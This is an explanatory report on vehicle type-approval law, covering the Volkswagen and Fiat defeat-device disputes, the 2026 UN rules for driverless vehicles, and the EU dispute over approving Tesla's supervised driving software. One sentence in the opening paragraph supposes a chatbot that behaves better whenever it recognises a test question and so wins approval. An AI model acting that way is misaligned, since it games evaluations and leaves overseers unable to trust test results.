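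European authorities had approved these cars without finding it. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. The European laboratory test lasted about twenty minutes and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. A fixed test is easy to repeat in another country, which helps authorities trust one another's results, but software can be written to recognise it. A chatbot that behaved better whenever it recognised a test question could win approval in the same way.

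The dispute that followed in Europe took place under EU law. The UN has an emissions rule for cars, Regulation 83, and EU approval law includes UN Regulations as requirements or as alternatives, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. But the EU also has its own approval system, under which a car that one member state approves can be sold in all of them. A 2007 EU regulation bans defeat devices, except those needed to protect the engine from damage.

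Germany and Italy disagreed about whether that exception covered Fiat. After the Volkswagen affair, Germany tested other makers' cars and found that the Fiat 500X, which Italy had approved, reduced its exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, just longer than the official test. In May 2016 Fiat refused to attend a meeting with the German transport ministry, saying that only the Italian authorities were responsible for its approvals. Italy maintained that the cars were legal.

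Germany had no power to withdraw an Italian approval. EU law let a state refuse to register new cars for up to six months if they seriously harmed health or the environment, but Germany did not use this power against Fiat. At the end of August 2016 it asked the European Commission to intervene. Mediation failed, and in May 2017 the Commission opened proceedings against Italy. It considered Fiat's justification for the device inadequate, and asked whether Italy had failed to order corrections and impose penalties.

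A year after the German findings, governments were still arguing about the meaning of one exception. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in December 2020, in a case that began in France. It held that a device may protect the engine only against sudden and exceptional damage, not clogging or ageing. That left little room for systems that reduce exhaust cleaning during ordinary driving.

Article 4 of the UN agreement would have let Germany ban sales for as long as the fault remained, without the six-month limit. Italy could still have denied the fault and would have kept the power to withdraw the approval. Germany wanted the UN system to be stricter too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement* (2016) reports that Germany's representative told WP.29 his government had not been able to support the new version of the treaty. He wanted stronger approval procedures because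 of "recent incidents of non-compliant vehicles and approvals". Germany had to go along with the text because a qualified majority of EU states had already backed it.

The EU then changed its own law. From September 2017 new car models had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. Regulation 2018/858, which applied from September 2020, requires member states to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. It also assesses the national approval authorities. If one state restricts a car that another has approved and the two disagree, the Commission decides. National authorities still issue the approvals, and other member states must still accept them.

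The 1958 Agreement has no body with comparable powers. When Regulation 171 entered into force in September 2024, national authorities remained responsible for checking whether approved driver-assistance software behaved on the road as it had in the tests.

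## The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles: one text under two agreements

On 24 June 2026 governments at WP.29 adopted the first worldwide safety rules for vehicles that drive themselves. They adopted the requirements twice, as a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement and as a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. The 1958 Agreement relies on approvals that governments issue before vehicles are sold, and the United States issues none. American carmakers declare that their vehicles comply, and the federal regulator later tests some of the vehicles and can order recalls. A UN Regulation alone would have left out the United States and China, where driverless taxis already carry passengers.

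### The 1998 Agreement

Under UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), each state writes common rules into its own law, enforces them in its own way, and has no duty to accept another state's approvals. A state that relies on self-certification can therefore apply the same requirements as a state that approves each model before sale.

A global rule can start from a national one. Any member may ask the treaty's Executive Committee, on which all members sit, to list one of that member's regulations as a candidate. Listing requires a third of the votes, including that of the EU, Japan or the United States. A working party then reviews existing rules on the subject, including UN Regulations, and recommends a text.

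Adopting the text takes a consensus vote, meaning that no member present and voting objects. A single objection can block it, but the objector must send the UN Secretary-General a written explanation within 60 days. If it fails to do so, its vote counts as in favour, and if every objector fails to do so, the rule stands. Abstaining members count as not voting, so a government with doubts can abstain without blocking the rule.

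A state that votes in favour must put the text through its own rule-making process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously". It may still decide against the rule, but it must then give its reasons in writing within 60 days. If it has not decided after a year, it must report what it has done and when it expects to decide, and repeat this every year until it decides. States that abstained or were absent have none of these duties. A state can also let in products that meet the rule without adopting it.

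The preamble recognises the right of national, regional and local authorities to set stricter requirements. States that disagree about the treaty first negotiate. If that fails, they may agree to put the matter to the Executive Committee. Since the committee again decides by consensus, either side could presumably block a decision.

Some rules have taken many years to reach national law. The United States voted in November 2008 for a global rule on pedestrian protection, which limits the injury that a car's bonnet and bumper may cause. Its vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed an American version only in September 2024, and it covered only head injuries. WP.29 established a rule on hydrogen vehicles in June 2013, and NHTSA issued standards based on it in January 2025.

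Members have also neglected the yearly reports. In June 2025 the Executive Committee asked for them again and called them one of the main obligations under the treaty, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement of the global registry* (2025). Carmakers use them to find out what kind of certification each country requires. A government that votes in favour commits itself to a procedure with no final deadline. That makes agreement easier to reach, but carmakers can tell little from the vote about which rules will apply in that country, or when.

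### The vote of 24 June 2026

A group with six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, prepared the driverless-vehicle rules. It held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings in the last two years, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Canadian co-chair of an earlier group had stressed "agreement neutrality", meaning that governments could use the work under either treaty. The drafters followed this principle, for example by replacing "approval authority" in one paragraph of the global technical regulation because some members of its treaty have no such authority.

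Twelve members voted for the global technical regulation: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, and GlobalAutoRegs gives no reasons. India, another member, appears on neither list. Any one of the twelve could have blocked the text, and they include governments that agree on little else. But those in favour promised only to consider the rule at home, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

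The requirements now exist as UN Regulation 185, still in draft, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the other version as global technical regulation 26.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global technical regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed | Four fifths of the votes cast | No objection from any member voting |
| Next step | Six months in which states may object | Each state that voted in favour starts its own rule-making |
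| Who reviews the maker's evidence | The authority that grants the approval | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Approvals from other states | States that apply the regulation must accept them | No duty to accept them |
| Options for a state that disagrees | Object within six months, or leave later with a year's notice | Object with written reasons, abstain, or decline to adopt the rule and explain why |

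The UN Regulation had not entered into force by early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object, until about 30 January 2027. Unless objections block the regulation, it takes effect when that period ends, though a state may give notice that it will apply it later. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date of entry into force roughly a month after the vote, which does not fit this timetable.

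Before the vote, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) recommended that the EU support both versions. The Commission expected common rules to help European carmakers export and to prevent national differences within the EU.

WP.29 also had to update its older rules, many of which assume that someone sits behind a steering wheel. Expert groups reviewed the existing regulations and by June 2026 had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Without these changes, a car with no manual controls could have met the new regulation but failed an old one on steering or warning lights.

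### What the rules require

The rules apply to software that can do all the driving under conditions its maker defines, such as on motorways in dry weather. Some of these systems need a person to take over when they reach their limits, while others do not. The rules do not cover software that assists a driver who remains responsible.

When the system is driving, it must obey traffic law and avoid collisions with anything that matters to safety. If something fails, it must fall back to a safer state or hand over to the user in an orderly way. Overall, it must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a review by lawyers at the firm Covington. The rules set no single score for deciding whether a system meets this standard, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone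 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The maker has to show this through a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It consists of claims, arguments that support them, and evidence for the arguments. A maker might claim that its car gives way to cyclists at roundabouts, argue that its tests cover the ways cyclists behave there, and supply the results. A reviewer could object that the results are unreliable, that no test included a cyclist without lights, or that the claim leaves out electric scooters.

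Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation lets a maker try millions of situations that would be too rare or too dangerous to stage, but the results would be falsely reassuring if the simulated pedestrians behaved unrealistically, so makers must show that their simulation tools are credible. The authority audits the maker's choice of scenarios and can run tests of its own. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed guidance allowing these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system was designed for. Letting the authority choose the tests makes it harder for makers to cheat as Volkswagen did on emissions.

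The maker must also run an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures by which a company finds and controls risks from design until the last vehicle is retired. This is a requirement on the company rather than a behaviour standard. It matters because no reviewer can inspect every line of software or every test, and a reviewer who trusts the company's procedures has more reason to trust the evidence they produce.

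Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. After sale, the maker must monitor how its vehicles perform and report significant safety events to the authorities. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds that define a critical event. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested that makers analyse every occurrence, though an analysis need not always lead to a correction.

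*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, treats monitoring as the real test. It calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a validation of the technology, and warns that a vehicle may drive well technically while ordinary owners misunderstand when they have to take over.

### Judgement in place of pass marks

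Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach makes sense because no list of tests can cover everything that happens on a road, whereas a braking test can cover most of what a brake has to do.

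Counting crashes does not solve the problem either. Suppose, for illustration, that careful human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. If a driverless system had the same rate, its chance of covering D kilometres without a fatal crash would be e^(−D/100 million), which falls to 5 per cent at about 300 million kilometres. The maker would have to drive that far without a fatal crash to be 95 per cent confident that its system was no worse than a careful human. After a major software update, that evidence might no longer apply.

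American officials and the car industry have supported the approach. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)). Associations of carmakers and their suppliers told WP.29 in June that safety cases ensure a high level of safety and leave room for innovation. Carmakers also have an interest in rules that let them choose their own evidence.

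Recognition is harder when a rule calls for judgement, because two competent authorities can reach different answers about the same vehicle. One way to apply the human comparison is to calculate what a reference driver would have done. A car's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with braking of 7 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts in one second stops in 27.7 metres, while one who takes one and a half seconds needs 34.6 metres.

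Suppose a driverless car stops in 32 metres, and a child steps out 30 metres ahead. The car hits the child. The quicker driver would have avoided the child, but the slower one would also have hit them. An authority that takes the quicker driver as its model of care would reject the car. An authority that uses the slower driver would find that the car stops sooner and might approve it. The two could reach different decisions from the same measurements because their standards of care differ.

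When Japan recognises a Dutch approval of a headlamp, it has to trust that the Dutch authority measured the light correctly, but it could repeat the measurement. For a driverless car approved under the UN Regulation, Japan would have to accept the Dutch authority's opinion that the maker's safety case was convincing. To check that opinion, Japanese officials would have to read the safety case themselves, which is much of the work that recognition is supposed to save.

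It would also be harder to show that an approved car breaks the rules. The 1958 Agreement lets a state ban a product that fails the regulation, but one crash does not prove that a system is less safe than a careful driver, because careful drivers crash too. The Fiat dispute dragged on even though the rules in that case were worded more precisely.

Recognising another country's approval is harder for driving systems than for headlamps because traffic law differs between countries. A system approved on Dutch evidence may follow Dutch road signs and rules of priority but not British ones. The British regulator has already dealt with this problem under an earlier UN Regulation on automated lane keeping. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Provisional GB Type Approval Scheme* describes a review of every approval under that Regulation before the government adds a vehicle to its official list of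 self-driving vehicles. The agency checks that the approval covers the United Kingdom and that the documents contain adequate evidence of compliance with British traffic rules. It says that the review does not affect the duty to recognise the approval. Britain therefore accepts the vehicle as approved and decides separately whether it counts as self-driving there. This division seems sensible, though a maker has to satisfy a second authority before it can sell the feature as self-driving.

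Some receiving authorities will have little capacity to judge a safety case. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competence of approval authorities also covered receiving authorities. The United Kingdom's representative replied that it covered only granting authorities, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This spares small countries the cost of hiring specialists for approvals they will never issue. It also means a country may have to accept a driverless car that none of its officials could assess, much as many aviation authorities accepted the 737 MAX.

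### The guidance document and the workshops

To narrow these differences, WP.29 asked for a document that explains the requirements and gives examples. It adds no new obligations. Its drafts cover almost every part of the rules, from safety management to the tests an assessor may run.

Much of the drafting concerns phrases that authorities could interpret differently. The rules forbid a driverless car to disrupt traffic unreasonably. A strict reading could rule out joining a motorway, because other drivers have to adjust their speed. The United Kingdom proposed text explaining that normal interaction like this is allowed, including slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn. For tests, the Commission wanted participants to reflect the range of likely users and not to be only engineers, who may respond to a warning faster than other people. It also encouraged makers to explain their choice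 of sample size, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The hardest phrase to interpret is the "competent and careful" driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed that makers should explain how they determine and apply this level of driving, taking account of national differences. They could use either a calculation based on a reference driver or an approach based on the behaviour expected of a good driver. Authorities could then see how a maker set the level but still disagree about whether it is right. A single required reaction time would make approvals more alike, but it would have to suit both Oslo in winter and Lagos at rush hour, and makers could tune their systems to that number.

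In a series of workshops that began in June 2024, participants drafted the parts that differ between the two agreements, which are the explanation of reasons for the global technical regulation and the approval procedures for the UN Regulation. They also worked on the guidance, and they were still working on mutual recognition late in the process. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper of October 2024 on information sharing, peer review and recognition, a concept from carmakers a year later, and a British amendment to the recognition text in November 2025. Before the vote in June, the group that wrote the rules had already put a review of the recognition provisions on its list of future work.

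Workshops may do more for mutual recognition than any definition. Officials who discuss the same safety case can learn where their colleagues are strict or lenient, and may become more willing to accept one another's decisions. The chair of the working party on automated vehicles proposed continuing the workshops from mid-2026 to support use of the new rules, following the example of an earlier series on vehicle cybersecurity.

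The guidance is due later than the regulation. In June 2026 the plan was to present it informally at WP.29's next session, in November, and to submit it for formal consideration in March 2027. If objections don't block the UN Regulation, it will take effect about two months before that March date. States therefore have to decide whether to object before they have an agreed interpretation of the regulation, and the first approvals could also come before there is one.

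### National rules after the vote

In January 2026 China's representative announced a national regulation that would be based on the draft common text, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the country's own regulatory system, GlobalAutoRegs reports. After the vote in June, China said it was willing to implement the global rules. Both statements are compatible with the 1998 Agreement, which allows stricter national requirements. But a foreign carmaker whose vehicle meets the common text might still need to provide further evidence or change the vehicle before selling it in China.

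Before the United States voted, NHTSA published the draft on 23 January 2026 and invited public comment within 30 days, a deadline it later extended. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, and how they might affect innovation. It described the next step as incorporating "parts or all" of the rule into national law, with a written explanation from any country that finds it cannot do so.

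Having voted in favour, the United States now has to start that process. American law requires NHTSA to state its vehicle safety standards in objective terms. A stopping distance meets that condition, but "as safe as a careful driver", shown through a maker's own argument, may not. Self-certification is also a problem, because the maker would declare its own safety case convincing and the regulator might not read it until after a crash. NHTSA could adopt the more concrete parts, such as data recording and incident reports, and leave out the rest. The United States would then have met its obligation while applying a noticeably different rule.

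American regulators are also changing their older standards one at a time. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it plans to adapt the rules on lighting, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear selection to vehicles without manual controls. WP.29 made similar changes to its own regulations in June. Even if both sides adopted identical requirements for the driving software, the rest of the vehicle would still have to meet two sets of rules.

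The 1958 Agreement offers carmakers more certainty. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after adoption, with Japan and South Korea likely to follow. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers had feared vehicles developed for one market would be shut out of others. Mutual recognition removes much of that fear among countries that apply the UN Regulation. The fear largely remains for sales between those countries and the United States or China, although a maker can reuse much of its evidence.

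### Animals as road users

A proposal from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the effects of AI on animals and other sentient beings, shows how values can enter a technical definition. In May 2026 its expert asked the working party to include animals in the term "other road user". The working party's experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving and listed their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some questioned whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group agreed to return to the question in July, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

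Avoiding a cow protects the passengers, so every government has a reason to require it. A hedgehog poses no danger to the car, and a rule to brake for one might endanger the driver behind. Authorities could agree on a size above which cars must try to avoid an animal, and test whether they do. Governments may differ on whether a small animal's life is worth a slight risk to people, and the reply about insects does not resolve that question.

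To keep the two texts the same, governments would have to pass any change to the definition under both agreements. Four fifths of the votes would be enough to change the UN Regulation, but a single objector could block the change to the global technical regulation. Governments would then have to drop a change that most of them wanted or let the two texts differ. The same concern arose in June, when WP.29 considered an amendment to a vehicle noise regulation that replaced a reference to a global technical regulation with one to the matching UN Regulation. The European Commission said the amendment was meant to avoid possible future divergence between the two texts.

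## Tesla's driving software in the EU: one authority approves, others object

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla software that can steer, brake, accelerate and change lanes on city streets and motorways while a person supervises. Because it needs supervision, the software falls outside the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. The approval took effect only in the Netherlands. Before Tesla could offer the software elsewhere in the EU, other governments had to accept the Dutch judgement that it was safe enough. Several objected, and EU states spent much of the year arguing over it.

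### What RDW approved

RDW classes FSD as driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible and must stay in control. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are available to steer. The system warns inattentive drivers and temporarily locks them out if they persist. RDW also cautions against judging the software by American experience, because Tesla uses different versions in Europe and the United States.

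Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the UN rule on driver assistance. RDW therefore used the exemption in Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) for new technology that conflicts with existing vehicle rules. Ford already had an Article 39 approval for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

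To get the exemption, the maker must explain why the new technology conflicts with the rule and describe its effects on safety and the environment. It must also present test results proving that the product protects people at least as well as the rule would. The UN's exemption procedure has a similar equivalence test. An approval then extends to other EU countries in stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Where the approval counts | Options for a state that disagrees |
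|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval | The granting authority | Its own country | Do nothing |
| Individual acceptance | Each other state, by writing to the granting authority | That state | Decline to accept |
| EU authorisation | The European Commission, after a committee vote | All 27 member states | Vote against, but accept the system if outvoted |
| Refusal | The European Commission | Nowhere, once the provisional approval ends six months later | None under Article 39 |

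The committee consists of officials from the member states. The Commission's proposal passes only if at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of the 27) support it and they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of that population. If both had voted against Tesla, they could have blocked approval with the support of two smaller states, such as Sweden and Finland.

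### RDW's evidence

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. The authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe. Its experts checked how Tesla had collected its data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

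The analysis compared test vehicles running FSD with recent Teslas without it. If trained drivers were supervising the software, they were probably more careful than ordinary owners would be, which would make the software look better than it is in everyday use.

RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands since the approval, "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about common faults but is weak evidence about deaths. Suppose again that careful drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. A system as safe as those drivers would have a 79 per cent chance of covering 24 million kilometres without one, and a system twice as dangerous would have a 62 per cent chance.

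RDW has also softened its claim. In April it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. After the June debate it called the system "at least as safe". The weaker claim may be enough for an exemption, which requires only equivalent protection.

The public cannot check either claim. RDW says that makers share commercially sensitive information with it, which limits what it can publish. *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News and based on emails between regulators, quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Other authorities can check more than the public can, because Article 39 obliges the granting authority to send them a file with the maker's reasons, safety measures and test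 results. But a Tesla manager was already lobbying Swedish officials for approval four days after the Dutch decision, before regulators had reviewed any documentation.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions and attached them to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), its letter to the Commission dated 30 April. ETSC asked whether RDW had tested the system in other countries and at night, and how well the sensors detect a phone in the driver's hand. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months. American investigators had concluded in March that such overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes with assisted driving systems in the United States. The US vehicle safety regulator was also investigating whether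 the American version of FSD ran red lights and failed to warn drivers when glare impaired its cameras.

RDW and ETSC were partly making different comparisons. ETSC cites research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking. RDW compares FSD with other driver-assistance systems. Both could be right, since a system can be as safe as its competitors without preventing additional crashes. ETSC is asking for a benefit that Article 39 does not require.

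### Tesla's own crash figures

Tesla says the system saves lives, but its crash figures deserve less weight than RDW's tests. A crash rate depends on what the company counts as a crash, which roads the cars use and how old the cars in the comparison are. Drivers may also switch assistance on where driving is easy and off where it is hard, which would make the software look better than it is.

*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined Tesla's method for Reuters found that the company's study gives no evidence for the claim. ETSC also cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* describes an earlier Reuters investigation that drew on interviews with nine data labellers and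 a former self-driving engineer. These reports do not show that RDW was misled. RDW reviewed the data and ran its own tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much its conclusion relied on Tesla's numbers.

### Speeding, ice and misuse

The emails Reuters obtained came from regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway. Norway is not an EU member, so it has no vote in the committee.

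In January, after Tesla had demonstrated the system in winter conditions, Finnish official Jukka Juhola wrote to the others to ask whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving "also on icy 80 km/h roads". The Nordic regulators also wondered how the software would handle moose. These questions are hard to answer with Dutch evidence, however carefully RDW collected it, because the Netherlands has few icy country roads and no wild moose.

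Regulators also discussed whether drivers could get round the features meant to stop them using their phones, and whether the name Full Self-Driving would lead them to think the car drives itself. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, was "quite surprised" to learn in April that Tesla allowed the system to speed, and thought regulators should not permit it.

Danish regulator Frank Schack Rasmussen wrote that Tesla's cars performed very well in rush-hour traffic in Copenhagen, and a Dutch colleague praised how the system handled the Arc de Triomphe roundabout in Paris. Regulators were less pleased with Tesla's campaign for approval. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had encouraged customers to pressure them, and owners flooded them with emails. A Tesla policy manager apologised to a Norwegian official and conceded that such messages usually do not help.

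Sweden's Transport Administration formally objected in a letter to the EU committee dated 30 April. It recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems systematically break the limit could undermine both the law and the safety benefits expected of automation. However, a different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden on the committee, and in June it was still working out a national position, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). A spokesperson for the Transport Administration understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function.

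### Who answers for the speed

Tesla gave European drivers two functions that affect speed. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the traffic around it. Speed Offset lets the driver set a margin above the posted limit, originally up to 50 per cent.

Denmark accepted the Dutch approval on 9 June and saw no obstacle in Speed Offset. Tanja Skyum-Nielsen of the Danish road authority said that FSD only assists drivers, who remain fully responsible for keeping to the limit. They can easily adjust the speed, as with cruise control, according to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026). The authority also judged that the system makes driving safer. FDM, the Danish motorists' association, agreed that the driver is legally responsible but thought Speed Offset sent the wrong signal. An Estonian official gave Reuters much the same reason as Denmark for accepting the system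 but still worried about speeding.

The Danish argument settles who pays the fine, but it does not protect pedestrians, because a car needs more room to stop at a higher speed whoever chose that speed. The figures below assume that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a reaction time of one second.

| Speed in a 30 km/h zone | Stopping distance | Speed at the point where a car driving at the limit would have stopped |
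|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (no margin) | 13.3 m | 0 km/h |
| 33 km/h (10 per cent margin) | 15.2 m | 18 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50 per cent margin) | 23.7 m | 43 km/h |

With a 50 per cent margin over the speed limit, the car has barely started braking at the point where a car driving at the limit would have stopped. A 10 per cent margin is far less dangerous, but the car would still be moving at the speed of a bicycle at that point and could hit someone.

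ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (September 2026) calls on governments to reject both speed functions. An Article 39 exemption can excuse a breach only where the new technology causes the conflict with the rule. I find it hard to see how speeding qualifies. A car can steer itself without exceeding the limit, and Tesla could remove the margin without changing the rest of the system.

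### What changed

Germany did not accept the Dutch approval, but its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed EU-wide approval on 6 October. He had met Tesla in September, and the two sides had agreed that the system may drive up to 10 per cent above the speed limit. Tesla also proposed the new name, because the ministry considered the old one misleading.

On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Jakobi adds that the margin now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, that the system warns inattentive drivers earlier, and that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

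France's government opposed the system in July and decided in September to run its own tests. On 4 December transport minister Philippe Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour, according to another Reuters story, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026). The ministry asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and to respond promptly to feedback from French drivers.

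Sweden has not publicly changed its position. Stan, citing Reuters, still listed it among the countries with concerns on 7 October, after the German agreement on 10 per cent. The smaller margin does not meet the demand in the Swedish letter, which was to remove the ability to speed altogether.

France, Germany and other states won these changes because they did not have to accept the Dutch approval. An ordinary EU approval would have bound them from the start, leaving them to argue against the speeding function afterwards, as Germany did over Fiat's diesel engines. Tesla needed their votes here, so it had reason to make concessions. Dutch and Danish drivers got the lower margin too, although their authorities had been content with the higher one.

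### The vote expected on 15 December

The committee first discussed the system on 5 May. RDW's presentation was scheduled for 20 minutes but was extended to 60, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). The committee was due to return to the subject on 30 June, and Finland's transport agency then expected a vote in October. The vote was delayed, and on 25 November a Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the next meeting would be on 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

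A vote on that day is likely, but ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, describes it only as possible. Jakobi reports that the Commission is preparing a draft decision, and that the Netherlands sent in a revised list of changes on 10 November. In a letter, the Commission wrote that everyone involved still thought technical changes were needed to resolve the safety concerns.

By early December twelve states had accepted the Dutch approval at home, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi. These acceptances do not reliably show how states will vote. Estonia accepted the system in the spring without deciding how it would vote, while Germany and France support EU approval but have not accepted the system at home. If all twelve vote in favour, the Netherlands, Germany and France would bring the total to exactly fifteen, so if any of these states did not vote in favour, another would have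 to take its place.

The population requirement may be harder to meet, because most of the accepting states are small. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands together have about half of the EU's population. The proposal would still need support from Spain, Poland or many smaller countries.

ETSC has urged governments to vote no. *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (San Vicente, 2026) mentions measurements in Brussels, where the system exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches in 30 km/h zones. The sample is small, and the result depends on which margin the driver had chosen, but it shows that the system does sometimes speed in residential streets.

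### If the vote fails

Reuters reports that a rejection would invalidate the approvals in the Netherlands and in the states that followed it. Under Article 39, however, the Dutch approval ends six months after the date of a Commission decision refusing authorisation, so a vote that falls short does not by itself start the six-month period. The Commission could still put a revised proposal to the committee, perhaps one without any speeding margin.

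After a formal refusal, states could no longer accept the system one by one, because the Dutch approval would end. Denmark's road authority expects that national approvals based on it would end too. This contradicts electrive's report in May that states could still accept the system individually if the EU route failed. Bilger has suggested that Germany would look at what it could do alone, but it would have no Dutch approval left to accept.

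If the approval ended, dealers could still sell cars already built to the approved design, and owners could register them, in the states that had accepted the approval. This exception suits a physical part better than software that a company can change remotely. Article 39 does not expressly address whether Tesla would have to switch the system off in cars already on the road.

### If the vote succeeds

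Tesla could then offer the system in all 27 states, including any that voted no. The company would choose when to activate it in France and on which cars (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*). The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months. Sweden would have to admit a system that its Transport Administration advised it to reject. Under the UN exemption procedure, it could have refused the system by giving notice that it disagreed.

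A yes vote would also have consequences outside the EU. Once the Commission has authorised an exemption from a UN Regulation, Article 40 obliges it to propose a change to that Regulation. ETSC objects that a closed committee would then be setting policy for assisted driving in general, without hearing from road safety groups or the rest of the industry. It wanted the Commission to hold public discussions and reach consensus before any vote.

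The Commission may have trouble getting the change adopted. ETSC reported in April that the United Kingdom and Japan wanted to pause work on the driver-assistance rules at WP.29, but governments adopted further amendments in June. The EU would probably also need votes from other parties to reach the four-fifths threshold. If the UN rule stays as it is, the Netherlands can ask the Commission to extend Tesla's exemption, which would require another vote in the same committee.

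## The EU and the US: accepting each other's tests, and sometimes each other's rules

When EU governments disagree about Tesla's software, a committee vote can settle the matter for all 27 states. The EU and the United States have no such vote, so each side's regulators have to be persuaded to trust the other's work. After four years of negotiation, the European Community (since absorbed into the EU) and the United States concluded an *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) with annexes for six sectors. Three of the annexes work today, one of which took two decades to come into full use.

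### The 1998 agreement

The agreement commits each side to accept the other's test and inspection results, but Article 4 explicitly excludes accepting the other's rules. Under Article 15, each side can still set its own level of protection and recall or ban a product it considers dangerous.

Large companies wanted the agreement most. The Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a group of chief executives, campaigned for one standard and one test that every country would accept. Estimates of the savings reached more than $1.5 billion, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. Some firms also hoped the agreement would loosen regulation at home.

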